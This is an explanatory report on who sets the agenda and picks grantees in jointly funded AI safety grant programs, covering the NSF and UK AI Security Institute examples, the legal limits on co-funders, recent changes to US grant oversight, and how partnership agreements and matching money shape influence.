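# Who sets the agenda and picks the grantees in jointly funded AI safety programs

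## How jointly funded AI safety grant programs are run

In a jointly funded grant program, a public body and at least one other organization pay for research that outside scientists propose and carry out. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, the other funders have been charitable foundations, AI companies, investors and public bodies from other countries. One public body, the lead agency, runs the program and receives the proposals. Any other organization that adds money, computing time or services is a co-funder, and one that pays less than half of the budget is a minority funder. Some co-funders build or sell the kind of system the research is about, so they have a stake in which questions the researchers study.

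### From agreement to renewal

A program begins when the funders agree on how much each will pay, who will choose the projects and what each funder will get to see. They can pool their money in one budget and have one body decide how to spend it. Or they can fund in parallel, sharing an applicant list while each chooses and pays for its own projects.

The lead agency then publishes a call, which invites proposals and sets out what the program will fund. (The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, the federal agency that pays for much of the country's basic research, uses the word "solicitation".) The agency decides much of the agenda at this stage. In the call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF ruled out research on securing AI systems against adversaries before any reviewer was chosen. It also required every proposal to contain four labelled sections, "Components", "Rationale",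 "Safety Plan" and "Validation", and warned that it would return unread any proposal that lacked them. Reviewers then had to judge those four sections as well as apply the agency's usual criteria.

Researchers write their proposals, usually over about three months for NSF programs, and send them to the lead agency. Experts then assess each proposal against the published criteria in a merit review. The award decision comes next and, unlike a score or recommendation, is final and binding.

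Grantees report on their work during the grant. Those with multi-year NSF grants must submit a report every year, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a short summary of the results for the public. The funders again decide the program's future, and can pay for another round, bring in new partners or let it lapse.

### Who decides at the NSF

At the NSF, the central role belongs to the program officer, an employee who chooses the reviewers and recommends whether to fund each proposal. According to the NSF's page on the life of a proposal, program officers first check that a proposal is complete and follows the rules, then find outside experts to review it, usually at least three. The experts apply the two criteria that the NSF uses for everything it funds, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society).

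The reviewers only advise. Top marks from all of them are neither required for a grant nor enough to guarantee one, because the program officer also considers the portfolio, the full set of projects that the program has funded. The officer may want different approaches to the same question, some work in a new research area, or projects that meet "special program objectives". That last phrase gives the officer considerable discretion, particularly in a program whose objectives the NSF has written with a partner.

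The recommendation goes to a division director, the head of the unit that runs the program, whose approval generally completes the scientific side of the decision. A grants officer in a separate division then examines the business, financial and policy implications and signs the award. Only the grants officer can commit the NSF's money, so encouragement from a program officer is not a commitment to fund. The NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months but warns that grants involving a private funding source may take longer to review and process.

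### What has changed at the NSF since 2025

The NSF has kept these steps in the same order since its reorganization, but it has added a signature near the top of the approval chain and reduced outside review at the bottom. It is also no longer clear who does the division director's job.

The NSF lost 18.3% of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine. Managers also told the agency's governing board that they planned to cut the number of calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer and make each one broader. That probably leaves less room for small programs that have their own call and partner.

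Eos had earlier reported, citing *Science*, that the NSF would abolish the divisions in all eight of its directorates. In a January 2026 letter, the NSF told computer scientists that its computing directorate, which houses both American programs discussed below, had reorganized into six thematic sections. It did not say in the letter who would take over the division director's power of approval.

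According to NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, a staff memorandum of 1 December 2025, awards need an extra signature. After the division director agrees to an award, NSF's Chief Science Officer must give the final sign-off before the file goes to the grants officers. NSF attributes this requirement to an executive order on the oversight of federal grantmaking. The requirement appears in a paragraph about small conference grants, but its wording (sign-off is "still required for award recommendations") suggests a general rule that was already in force.

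The same memorandum lets program officers recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), issued a week later, lowered the minimum number of reviewers from three to two. Its explanation of the change allows NSF staff to write one of the two reviews, and the rule itself does not limit them to one, so program officers now depend less on outsiders in either case.

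A larger change has stalled. In the summer of 2026, the NSF released draft guidance to replace its policy guide. The draft would require an "NSF leadership official" to approve each recommendation, and the University of California (2026) objected that the NSF had not defined the term. Under the current guide, final approval normally happens at the division or office level. The university could not tell whether the draft renamed this step or added a political screen. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, a summary for a federation of biology societies, took it to mean review by senior leadership. The NSF (2026) planned a second round of comments and hoped to issue the guidance in early to mid fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. By 17 November, however, the agency had dropped, for now, its plan to align its grantmaking with a May proposal from the White House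 budget office, as van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. The requirement for the Chief Science Officer's sign-off comes from the earlier executive order, so it presumably still applies.

People outside the chain have also intervened in grants that the NSF had already made. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes a May 2025 message from Zachary Terrell, an affiliate of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants to terminate. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress that the White House is not involved in deciding which proposals the NSF funds. The message is about terminating grants, so it is not evidence about how new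 ones are chosen.

None of this bears directly on the two American programs below. Their calls and planned rounds came before 2025, under the older chain.

### Who decides in a British department

The British programs belong to the AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's *Grants* page sets out the steps for one fund. Applicants send a short expression of interest, and the institute draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted applicant then works with a "research sponsor" from the institute, typically for two weeks, to finish a full application. The institute decides whether to fund it within another four weeks. The page does not state which official makes that decision, so outsiders can trace less of the British process than of the American one.

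The institute and the grantee then sign a grant funding agreement. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, which gives it leverage over the project until the work ends.

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's largest program received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the shortlisting stage. The institute writes only that "we" made the shortlist. If that means its own staff, they made most of the rejections.

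### The three main cases

**Fairness in AI** was a joint NSF and Amazon program that funded research on bias in AI systems. Each partner planned to give about $10 million over three years. Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division in charge, told Nextgov that the NSF alone selected the projects and that Amazon sent its contributions separately (*How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*). The program was therefore a mixed design, in which one body chose the projects, as in pooled funding, but two bodies paid. At the time of the interview, the second group of grantees had just been named, a year after the first, and the NSF expected a third in 2022.

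**Safe Learning-Enabled Systems** was a partnership among the NSF, Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI) and the Good Ventures Foundation. The NSF published the call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years on about nine projects a year, with up to $1.5 million for the largest. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF, which was to regrant the money to researchers, an arrangement known as pooled funding. Under the call, the NSF made the award decisions.

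**The Alignment Project** is the AI Security Institute's fund for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with over £15 million and nine partners, including the AI company Anthropic, the foundation Schmidt Sciences and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Six more partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in February 2026, when the institute named its first 60 grantees. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute also lists seven expert advisers, mostly academics, who are to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project.

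### How much the co-funders paid

Each share below is the co-funder's contribution divided by the total for the program.

| Co-funder and program | Contribution | Program total | Share | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Fairness in AI | about $10M | about $20M | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | Both are intentions (Nextgov) |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $5M | $20M | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | Recommended grant (Open Philanthropy); planned total (NSF) |
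| OpenAI, Alignment Project | £5.6M | £27M | 5.6 ÷ 27 = about 21% | Pledge; sources differ on the total (UK AI Security Institute) |

Amazon, at about half, sits on the edge of the definition and is not strictly a minority funder. The other two clearly are.

Only one figure for these programs clearly describes awards rather than plans, and it covers a single round. The NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, slightly more money and slightly more projects than it had planned. The foundations' 25% share also assumes that the planned $20 million already included their $5 million. The call names all three partners and gives one total, which suggests that it did. If the $5 million was additional, the share falls to 5 ÷ 25, or 20%.

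The British total is harder to pin down. The UK government's February 2026 release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes OpenAI's money as a pledge and over £27 million as "now available". (MLex's *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026) reports the company's contribution in dollars.) The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page describes over £27 million as "awarded" in the first round. Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000, which is well within the range of grants but doesn't show whether the full amount was awarded. "Available" is the safer word until someone adds up the individual awards.

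AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and neither government release makes clear whether the fund's total includes them. If it includes them in full, OpenAI's share of the remaining £22 million is about 25%. The releases give no amounts for the institute itself, Anthropic, Microsoft or most of the other partners, so they don't show whether public money makes up most of the fund.

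### Programs for comparison

Programs without a private co-funder help show what such a funder changes. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, open since March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security. The institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants, the first scheme it delivered, funded 20 projects on how society can withstand risks from AI. Canada runs a research program through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). CIFAR and the Canadian AI Safety Institute both joined the Alignment Project when it launched.

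Here, a co-funder steers a program if the program funds different topics or projects than the lead agency would have funded without that co-funder. By this strict definition, a foundation that pays for research the agency already wanted has enlarged the program but not steered it. A co-funder that provides a fifth or a quarter of the budget has no sign-off in the NSF's approval chain, but it may have been involved when the agency wrote the call for proposals. Can a minority funder steer a public program, and if so, at which stage?

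## What US law lets a private co-funder do in review and award

Neither Amazon nor Open Philanthropy had an approval role in the NSF's decisions. Part of that exclusion comes from statute, and the rest from terms the agency chose to write into its calls for proposals. Anyone negotiating a new program needs to know which restrictions are statutory, because an agency can waive only the terms it set itself.

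Most of the relevant law regulates officials, so an official who agrees to a co-funder's excessive request may well break the law, though the co-funder usually doesn't by making it. The main exceptions are the bribery statute, which covers whoever offers the money, and 18 U.S.C. 209, which bars outsiders from topping up a federal employee's salary for government work.

### Gifts with strings attached

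A federal agency needs permission from Congress to keep a gift. Without it, officials must pay the money into the Treasury, so that donors can't enlarge a budget Congress has fixed. The NSF has this permission under 42 U.S.C. § 1870(f), which lets it use donated funds if the donor attaches no restriction except that they further "one or more of the general purposes of the Foundation".

A gift tied to AI safety fits that wording poorly. The NSF's purposes are as broad as promoting the progress of science, and AI safety is one part of one discipline. A 2007 amendment supports this strict reading. In it, Congress added an exception for money given for "specific prize competitions" in basic research, which it would hardly have needed if donors could already tie their gifts to specific activities. The strict reading is also better than a looser one, on which "one or more" lets a donor choose among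 the purposes and AI safety research plainly furthers one of them. On the looser reading, almost any tied gift to science would qualify, and the word "general" would add nothing.

The NSF did not explain in its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems how it could take $5 million from two foundations for a single program, so the answer has to be inferred from how it arranged the money. The call's sample acknowledgment refers to "funds provided to the National Science Foundation", so the foundations gave the money to the agency. The limits on topic are in the agency's own call. If the NSF commits itself to a program and a foundation then gives without conditions, the donor has imposed no restriction, even though everybody knows where the money will go.

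The distinction is thin, but it means that a donor in this position cannot enforce its wishes. If the NSF spent the money on another branch of science, the donor could only decline to give again. On the strict reading, the NSF would exceed its authority by accepting a gift agreement that reserved the money for AI safety. The agency would be the one at fault, because the clause binds the NSF.

Under the NSF's 2021 call for Fairness in AI, Amazon paid research teams separately, through a contract or gift. Because this money was not donated to the agency, the clause did not apply, and Amazon could attach its own conditions.

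Paragraph (h) of the same section lets the NSF accept unpaid volunteer services, which federal law bars most agencies from doing except in emergencies. So a co-funder could in principle provide the NSF with people as well as money.

### Merit review and conflicts of interest

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the government-wide rules on grants, known as the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR part 200). Section 200.205 requires agencies to run a merit review of discretionary awards (those where the agency chooses the recipient) against written standards. Section 200.112 requires agencies to have a conflict-of-interest policy and grantees to disclose potential conflicts. Neither section gives co-funders a role in review or bars them from one. The guidance binds grantees only once an agency has adopted it in its own rules (National Law Review, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions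 to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, 2026). Because a co-funder is not a grantee, the guidance applies to co-funders only by analogy.

The NSF sets out detailed rules in its Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG). Reviewers must disclose ties to an applicant, such as a shared employer, a family relationship or recent joint work. These tests suit a professor who might be judging a friend better than a company that sells AI products, which may have no tie to any applicant and still care a great deal which project wins. The guide binds NSF staff, reviewers and applicants, including a co-funder's employee who takes on one of those roles. Otherwise, its terms bind a co-funder only if the co-funder agrees to them.

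A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a grant decision, that affects their own financial interests or those of certain others, including an outside employer. It also covers "special government employees", who serve for no more than 130 days a year, with or without pay.

The law is strictest with a co-funder's staff when they work inside the government, where officials can at least supervise them. If the NSF appointed an Amazon engineer as a special government employee to help run a competition, section 208 would treat Amazon's financial interests as the engineer's own. The engineer would then commit a crime by advising on a grant that directly affected those interests, unless the agency granted a waiver or an exemption applied. Without the appointment, the engineer could email the same advice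 from Amazon to a program officer, and section 208 would not apply to the engineer.

A co-funder could also help a favored applicant through cost sharing, in which someone other than the agency pays part of a project's budget. A company could promise a university extra money if the university's proposal won, making the proposal look like better value. The NSF prohibited voluntary offers of this kind in both calls. It may be relaxing its position for research close to the market. Writing as the agency's acting head in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) said that its translational programs would use "industry cost-share where appropriate".

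### Reading the proposals

Proposals contain unpublished ideas, and sometimes trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The statute binds officials and a few groups working with them, including private-sector staff on assignment to an agency under one exchange program. A company does not violate the statute by reading a proposal it should not have seen, though the official who sent the proposal may have.

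Much therefore depends on what counts as legal authority. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation can provide that authority only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it and the agency followed the proper procedure. A sentence in a call for proposals does not meet that test. Consent is a stronger basis for sharing proposals with co-funders. Applicants who apply after reading that the co-funders will see the proposals have agreed to it. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call gave such notice in the clause that let the two foundations observe the review.

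Personal details come under another statute, the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets agencies share records for "routine uses" announced in advance. The NSF's privacy statement in the Fairness in AI call allows disclosure to "other entities" that need information for "a joint application review process". The same call states that Amazon will not receive proposal information. The disclosure clause is evidently standard text and, though it seems to permit showing proposals to Amazon when read alone, it is not proof that a co-funder saw anything. It is also unsettled whether a routine use alone could authorize an official to disclose a trade secret.

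### Advice from several funders at once

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders in order to get its advice. The agency must give the group a charter, balance its membership, announce its meetings and assign a federal official to it. Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the group may only advise. The NSF runs its proposal review panels under such charters and closes their meetings to protect the proposals' contents.

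One foundation that comments on a draft call is not a committee, and neither, as a rule, is a group of people who each give a personal opinion without trying to agree. A standing board of funders that meets to recommend topics jointly is much closer to what Congress had in mind, and an agency that relied on such a board without a charter would be taking a legal risk. The duties fall on the agency, so the co-funders would risk only losing this way to advise it.

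### The choice that officials must make themselves

Some work is "inherently governmental", meaning that it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. A 2011 OMB policy letter on what agencies may not hire contractors to do lists the selection of grant recipients as an example. A co-funder is not a contractor, so the doctrine applies to it by analogy. The analogy is close, because if an agency may not hire a company to choose its grantees, it is hard to see why it could let a company choose them in return for funding.

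Court decisions on delegation support the same conclusion more directly. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may not hand its decisions to an outside body unless Congress has allowed it, though the agency may take facts and advice from outsiders. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions. A co-funder may therefore recommend as much as it likes. A problem arises if officials adopt every recommendation without examining it, because the agency then has only nominal control.

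Whether a co-funder's veto is lawful depends on whose money it blocks. Once the NSF holds the money, a co-funder that could veto an award would be making the agency's decision for it. In parallel funding, a co-funder can decline to spend its own money without taking any decision away from the officials. In the Fairness in AI program, each partner was to manage its own agreements "at its own discretion". If Amazon had refused to sign with a team that the NSF had selected, the NSF could still have paid its own part, and the team would have had to find the rest elsewhere or do less.

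### Permitted, forbidden and unsettled acts

Courts have rarely considered co-funded research grants, so the classification below is based on the wording of the statutes, the NSF's policies and cases from other fields.

| Act by the co-funder | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting topics | Permitted | Officials must be free to say no. On the strict reading, a donor may not make a narrow topic a binding condition of a gift to the NSF. |
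| Commenting on a draft call | Permitted for a single funder; unsettled for a standing group | A group that gives joint advice may count as an advisory committee. |
| Naming reviewers | Permitted as a suggestion; forbidden as a final choice | NSF policy gives the choice to program officers. |
| Reading proposals | Permitted with clear notice to applicants; unsettled without it | Officials need legal authority or consent to disclose confidential information. |
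| Scoring proposals | Unsettled | NSF scores are only advice, so no delegation occurs, but conflict rules may exclude the co-funder's employee. |
| Vetoing an award | Forbidden for money the agency holds; permitted for the co-funder's own | Officials must decide how to spend public funds and donations to the agency. |
| Signing an award | Forbidden for the NSF's award; permitted for the co-funder's own agreement | Only a grants officer can commit the NSF. |

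The NSF stayed well within these limits in both programs. It could lawfully have shown Amazon the proposals, with notice, but chose to withhold them. A future co-funder could ask for more than Amazon got without a change in the law.

### The executive order of August 2025

In August 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, required agencies to have a senior appointee or their designee discuss applications with review panels or program offices before making discretionary awards (White House, 2025). The discussion is meant to ensure that awards fit the law, "agency priorities, and the national interest". Until an agency had this process in place, it could not issue a new call for applications without an appointee's approval.

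Career civil servants had made these decisions at the NSF, Zhang (2025) reported in *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants*. Under the order, agencies may still use peer review, but they may not routinely defer to it or treat it as "de facto binding". With a few exceptions, they must also write new grants so that the government can end them for its own convenience. This creates a financial risk for a co-funder, because the government could stop funding a project that the co-funder is still helping to pay for.

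Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and other critics argued that appointees would choose projects based on personal interest. The White House answered that the order restored merit. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, saw some value in making hidden political preferences explicit and thought a single official with good judgment could outperform a cautious panel. But his second point supports giving program officers more power, while the order gives power to the people above them.

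Carrie Wolinetz, a former adviser to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) director, objected that no one person can seriously review the agency's 60,000 applications, so the result will be either a long queue or a box-ticking exercise. Early evidence from the NIH suggests a queue. In WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026), a former NIH official recalls that awards she had signed came back stopped after the health department, OMB or the White House had flagged them. The agency committed its money about 44 days later in fiscal year 2025 than its average for the previous four years. Other disruptions that year may explain part of the delay.

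### How the NSF has applied the order

Political screening at the NSF may have begun before the order. According to Zhang, more than 100 employees signed a letter in July 2025 alleging that "unqualified political appointees" were running a "covert" second review of programs and proposals. A few weeks later, the order made a review of this general kind official policy.

The NSF then had to apply an order about political appointees without a politically appointed director, since the last one had resigned in April 2025 and a career official was standing in. It had the Chief Science Officer sign off on awards, but did not say in its December 2025 memorandum whether this officer counts as the "senior appointee". Two weeks later the NSF reorganized, and the heads of its directorates now report to the same officer, according to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*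 (2026), so the officer both supervises the directorates and approves the awards they recommend.

In the same memorandum, the NSF required all new calls that anticipate outside review to also advertise internal review as an option. It cited staff shortages and a backlog, not the order, as its reasons. The change still means that applicants can no longer tell from a call how much outsiders will contribute to the review.

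The NSF had prepared a new edition of its rulebook, the PAPPG, but postponed it in January 2026 because the order required OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance first. The NSF issued a supplement to the old edition instead.

OMB, with 41 other agencies and departments, proposed its rewrite of the Uniform Guidance on 29 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The merit review section, 200.205, would require every agency to designate a senior political appointee to review discretionary awards before issuing them, according to McDermott's *OMB proposes major overhaul of Uniform Guidance*. The guidance would also become a binding regulation, and Mondaq's *Proposed 2 C.F.R. Part 200 Changes* (2026) concludes that agencies would lose nearly all their room to interpret it. The NSF's arrangement with its Chief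 Science Officer is one such interpretation and might not survive.

Senate Democrats argued that OMB had exceeded its authority, and Congress then passed a stopgap spending law that bars OMB from finishing the rule. The president signed it on 2 September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The bar runs only through 11 December 2026, and Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) notes that it also covers any substantially similar rule. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the block still depended on that temporary law in late November. The law leaves the executive order in force.

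It is just as uncertain who will exercise the power at the NSF. The president nominated James O'Neill, an investor and former health official, as director in March 2026, and the acting head plans to leave at the end of the year. If the Senate has not confirmed O'Neill by then, agency leaders expect to work with the White House to find a stand-in, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*.

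### Does the order give outsiders a new way in?

The order gives co-funders no role, and no executive order can suspend a statute. An appointee who holds shares in an AI company, or is negotiating for a job there, must still stay out of any grant decision that affects the company and may not pass it a confidential proposal.

But the order changes whom an outsider needs to persuade. Before it, a company that disliked a proposal would have had to persuade a program officer, who then had to justify a refusal against written reviews. Now an appointee can refuse the same proposal because it does not serve "agency priorities", a standard broad enough to include a reason the company supplied. Section 208 covers financial interests, so it would not apply to an appointee who only agreed with the company about which AI research is useful. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would not cover a private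 conversation between the appointee and the company.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act's reporting rule applies more often at this level, and it binds outsiders directly. Firms that employ lobbyists must report work that includes contacting certain senior and political officials about the award of a grant. Most career program officers are not covered officials. The reports name the agency and the general issue, but would rarely reveal which proposal the lobbyist discussed.

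A co-funder could more easily use this route to block a project than to get one funded. The appointee sees an application after reviewers and staff have worked on it, so a project the co-funder favors would still have to get that far. The co-funder is more likely to be able to promote the work it favors earlier, when the appointee approves calls for proposals, because suggesting topics then could shape every proposal that follows.

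There is some evidence that officials have used outside lists in decisions about NSF grants, though not lists from a co-funder. The termination records that FedScoop described suggest that Zachary Terrell used a list from the Florida governor's office in spring 2025, before the order, in addition to the White House list. If so, an outside body got specific projects onto an official's list without merit review. Nothing in these records suggests that an AI company or a foundation has done the same.

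### The freer position of a British department

Ministers who run British departments, including the one that houses the AI Security Institute, can legally make agreements and grants without a specific statute for each one. Parliament must still approve the money, and the Treasury sets rules on gifts and on income that departments want to keep. Britain has no equivalent of the NSF's donation clause, which limits gifts to "general purposes", so a co-funder can openly give to the department for alignment research alone.

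The UK's legal protection for peer review is also narrower. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. The principle is that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after an expert assessment. The duty does not cover grants that a department makes itself. Civil servants may also decide in a minister's name, so the law does not reserve the final signature for an official like the NSF's grants officer.

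British law still limits how far a minister can share a decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a court quashed a planning refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide it. Parliament had given that power to one minister by statute, and a department making grants under its general capacity probably has more freedom to share decisions. It could seat an AI company's employee on a selection panel and count that person's vote, as long as officials kept the final say and dealt with conflicts of interest. Confidentiality would depend mainly on contracts, the common-law duty of confidence and data protection law. The division of power in the Alignment Project therefore depends largely on the agreements between the institute and its partners.

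## Agreeing on money and powers before the call is written

Within these legal limits, the funders can divide the money and powers as they like, and they settle most of this before applicants hear of the program. On its page for prospective partners, the NSF describes a four-stage process. First, the NSF and the partner look for a shared interest. They then sign a memorandum of intent, which states broadly that they mean to work together. Next, they write a partnership management plan, which records their roles, what each will contribute, and how involved the partner wants to be with the proposals and grantees. The NSF announces the program only in the fourth stage.

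A co-funder negotiates its access to proposals before any are written. It can join an existing program as it stands, add a new track to one, or create a new program with the agency, and its influence over the topic probably grows in that order.

### Pooled funding

When funders pool their money, the co-funder usually hands its share to the lead agency. A well-documented American example is BREAD, a program of basic research to help small farmers in developing countries. In 2007, Machi Dilworth, who headed an NSF biology division, called a former colleague who was moving to the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and asked if he wanted to work together. NSF and the foundation announced the program in 2009, and each was to give $24 million over five years.

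MSRI's *Partnerships*, the record of a 2015 workshop that the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute organized at the NSF, describes talks by Jane Silverthorne, an NSF official. She had to write a proposal to the Gates Foundation "just like anybody else", and the foundation's program officer worked on it with her. This surprised her because NSF program officers keep a clear distance from the people who write proposals. The foundation therefore helped plan the program before there was a call, by following its own grant-making procedure. Meanwhile, the NSF spent about six months on the legal steps needed to accept the money.

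Pooling is slow to arrange, but afterwards it is the simplest system for applicants, who write one proposal and sign one agreement. One public body is also responsible for every award. In return, the co-funder gives up control, since it can't easily take its money back if it dislikes the projects. Jill Pipher, a mathematician at the workshop, also worried that funders who combine their resources too thoroughly leave scientists with fewer places to apply.

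### Parallel funding

NSF officials also unofficially referred some BREAD applicants to the Gates Foundation. When a proposal earned high marks but was too practical for a basic-science program, they asked the researcher whether the foundation could get in touch. Nobody refused, and Silverthorne thought the referrals were almost as successful as the program itself. In this kind of arrangement, the foundation has full control over its own money but no control over the agency's.

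The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, has worked more closely with the NSF. The two have had a general agreement since the 1980s, which they renew every five years, and they add a specific agreement for each program. For example, they based a 2014 call on a joint workshop on computer hardware security. According to MSRI, the NSF typically manages the review and the consortium recommends reviewers from industry. Officials from both sides then choose the projects they will fund jointly, and each side signs its own agreement with the researchers and pays them separately. This gives the consortium a say in choosing projects that Amazon did not have in Fairness in AI.

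Parallel funding spares the agency the work of accepting private money and avoids the limits on restricted gifts. It moves some of the burden to grantees, who may have to satisfy two sets of conditions. It can also leave a project partly unfunded if one funder withdraws. In a cancer research program that began in 2014, the NSF and the National Cancer Institute were to support senior quantitative scientists, while two charities supported clinical fellows and postdoctoral researchers. Losing either source of funding would have left a team without one of these two groups.

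### An intermediary

The co-funder can instead give its money to a third organization, which holds it and pays it out. Participants at a September 2025 meeting between the NSF and 27 philanthropic organizations saw this as a practical solution when a foundation's rules on gifts don't fit federal ones. The foundation can then keep its own reporting requirements and expectations about results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*.

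An intermediary may be able to start faster than an agency that needs half a year to accept outside money. It can also take money from several small funders that lack the staff to negotiate separately. But it adds another party to coordinate, and accountability suffers if the public can't tell whether the intermediary only moves money or also makes decisions. Federal records laws generally don't cover a private organization's files. The co-funder's control depends on its contract with the intermediary, and applicants may never see that contract.

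### What the agreement should settle

The first document that partners sign with the NSF settles very little. Under the template in NSF's *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), neither side has to commit money, and either can leave on 90 days' written notice. If their representatives can't resolve a disagreement, they refer it to the head of the NSF directorate and that person's counterpart on the partner's side.

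By law, the NSF's conflict-of-interest rules apply to a co-funder's staff only if the co-funder accepts them. The template memorandum fills this gap by requiring partner employees who see non-public information to meet the same standards as NSF staff and reviewers. The NSF also expects them to sign the same form. But the memorandum states that it is not legally enforceable. If a partner broke these terms, the agency's most obvious remedy would be to stop sharing information with it.

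According to the NSF, partners can generally sign the memorandum in less than a month. Participants at the 2025 meeting described such documents as taking months. The template is newer than the meeting and may have shortened the process, but it leaves the hard questions for the management plan. That plan, or its British equivalent, should settle at least the following:

- How much each funder will pay and when, and whether the lead agency must spend a stated minimum of its own. Foundation boards hesitate when Congress could cut the public share in the next budget.
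- Who drafts the call, who may comment on it and who has the last word on its text.
- Which of the co-funder's employees may read proposals and reviews, and what the agency will tell applicants about this.
- Who chooses the reviewers, who makes the award decision, and whether a co-funder may refuse to pay for a project that the agency has selected.
- Whether other funders may join after the call is out, and on what terms.
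- Who pays for unfinished projects if a funder leaves. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems offered grants of up to four years, and 90 days' notice is short by comparison.
- What the funders will publish about the agreement. The NSF's template is "for internal use only", so outsiders won't see the division of powers unless the partners decide to disclose it.

### How a small share can move a larger budget

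The clause on the agency's minimum spending is more important than it may seem. If a foundation offered an agency $5 million for research on a topic on the condition that the agency add $15 million, the foundation would pay a quarter of a $20 million program. How much public money the offer added to the topic would depend on what the agency would have spent on it anyway.

Suppose the agency would have spent $6 million without the foundation's $5 million. It now spends $15 million, which is $9 million more, or $1.80 of additional public money for each private dollar. If the agency's total budget is fixed, the $9 million comes out of other research, and the foundation has steered the agency in the strict sense. If the agency would have spent $15 million anyway, the foundation has added $5 million to the program without changing how public money is spent.

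The result can also be negative. An agency that had planned to spend $18 million can meet the foundation's terms with $15 million and use the remaining $3 million for something else. The topic then gains only $2 million from a $5 million gift. If the agency had planned to spend $20 million, the topic gains nothing, and the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the agency does with the $5 million it saved. In every case, the calculation is the same:

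public money moved per private dollar = (agency spending with the offer − agency spending without it) ÷ co-funder's contribution

| Agency spending without the offer | Agency spending with the offer | Public money moved | Per private dollar | Gain for the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6M | $15M | +$9M | +$1.80 | $14M |
| $15M | $15M | $0 | $0 | $5M |
| $18M | $15M | −$3M | −$0.60 | $2M |
| $20M | $15M | −$5M | −$1.00 | $0 |

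In all four cases, the partners could truthfully announce that every private dollar came with three public ones, so that ratio doesn't show how much influence the foundation had. The figure that matters is in the first column, and only the agency can estimate it. An agency that wants the gift has a reason to estimate low, so a careful foundation would ask what the agency had spent on the topic in earlier years.

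The foundation could also ask the agency to promise not to spend less than before. With the NSF, it probably couldn't make that promise a binding condition of the gift, given the limits on restricted donations. The foundation could wait to pay until the agency had committed its own money.

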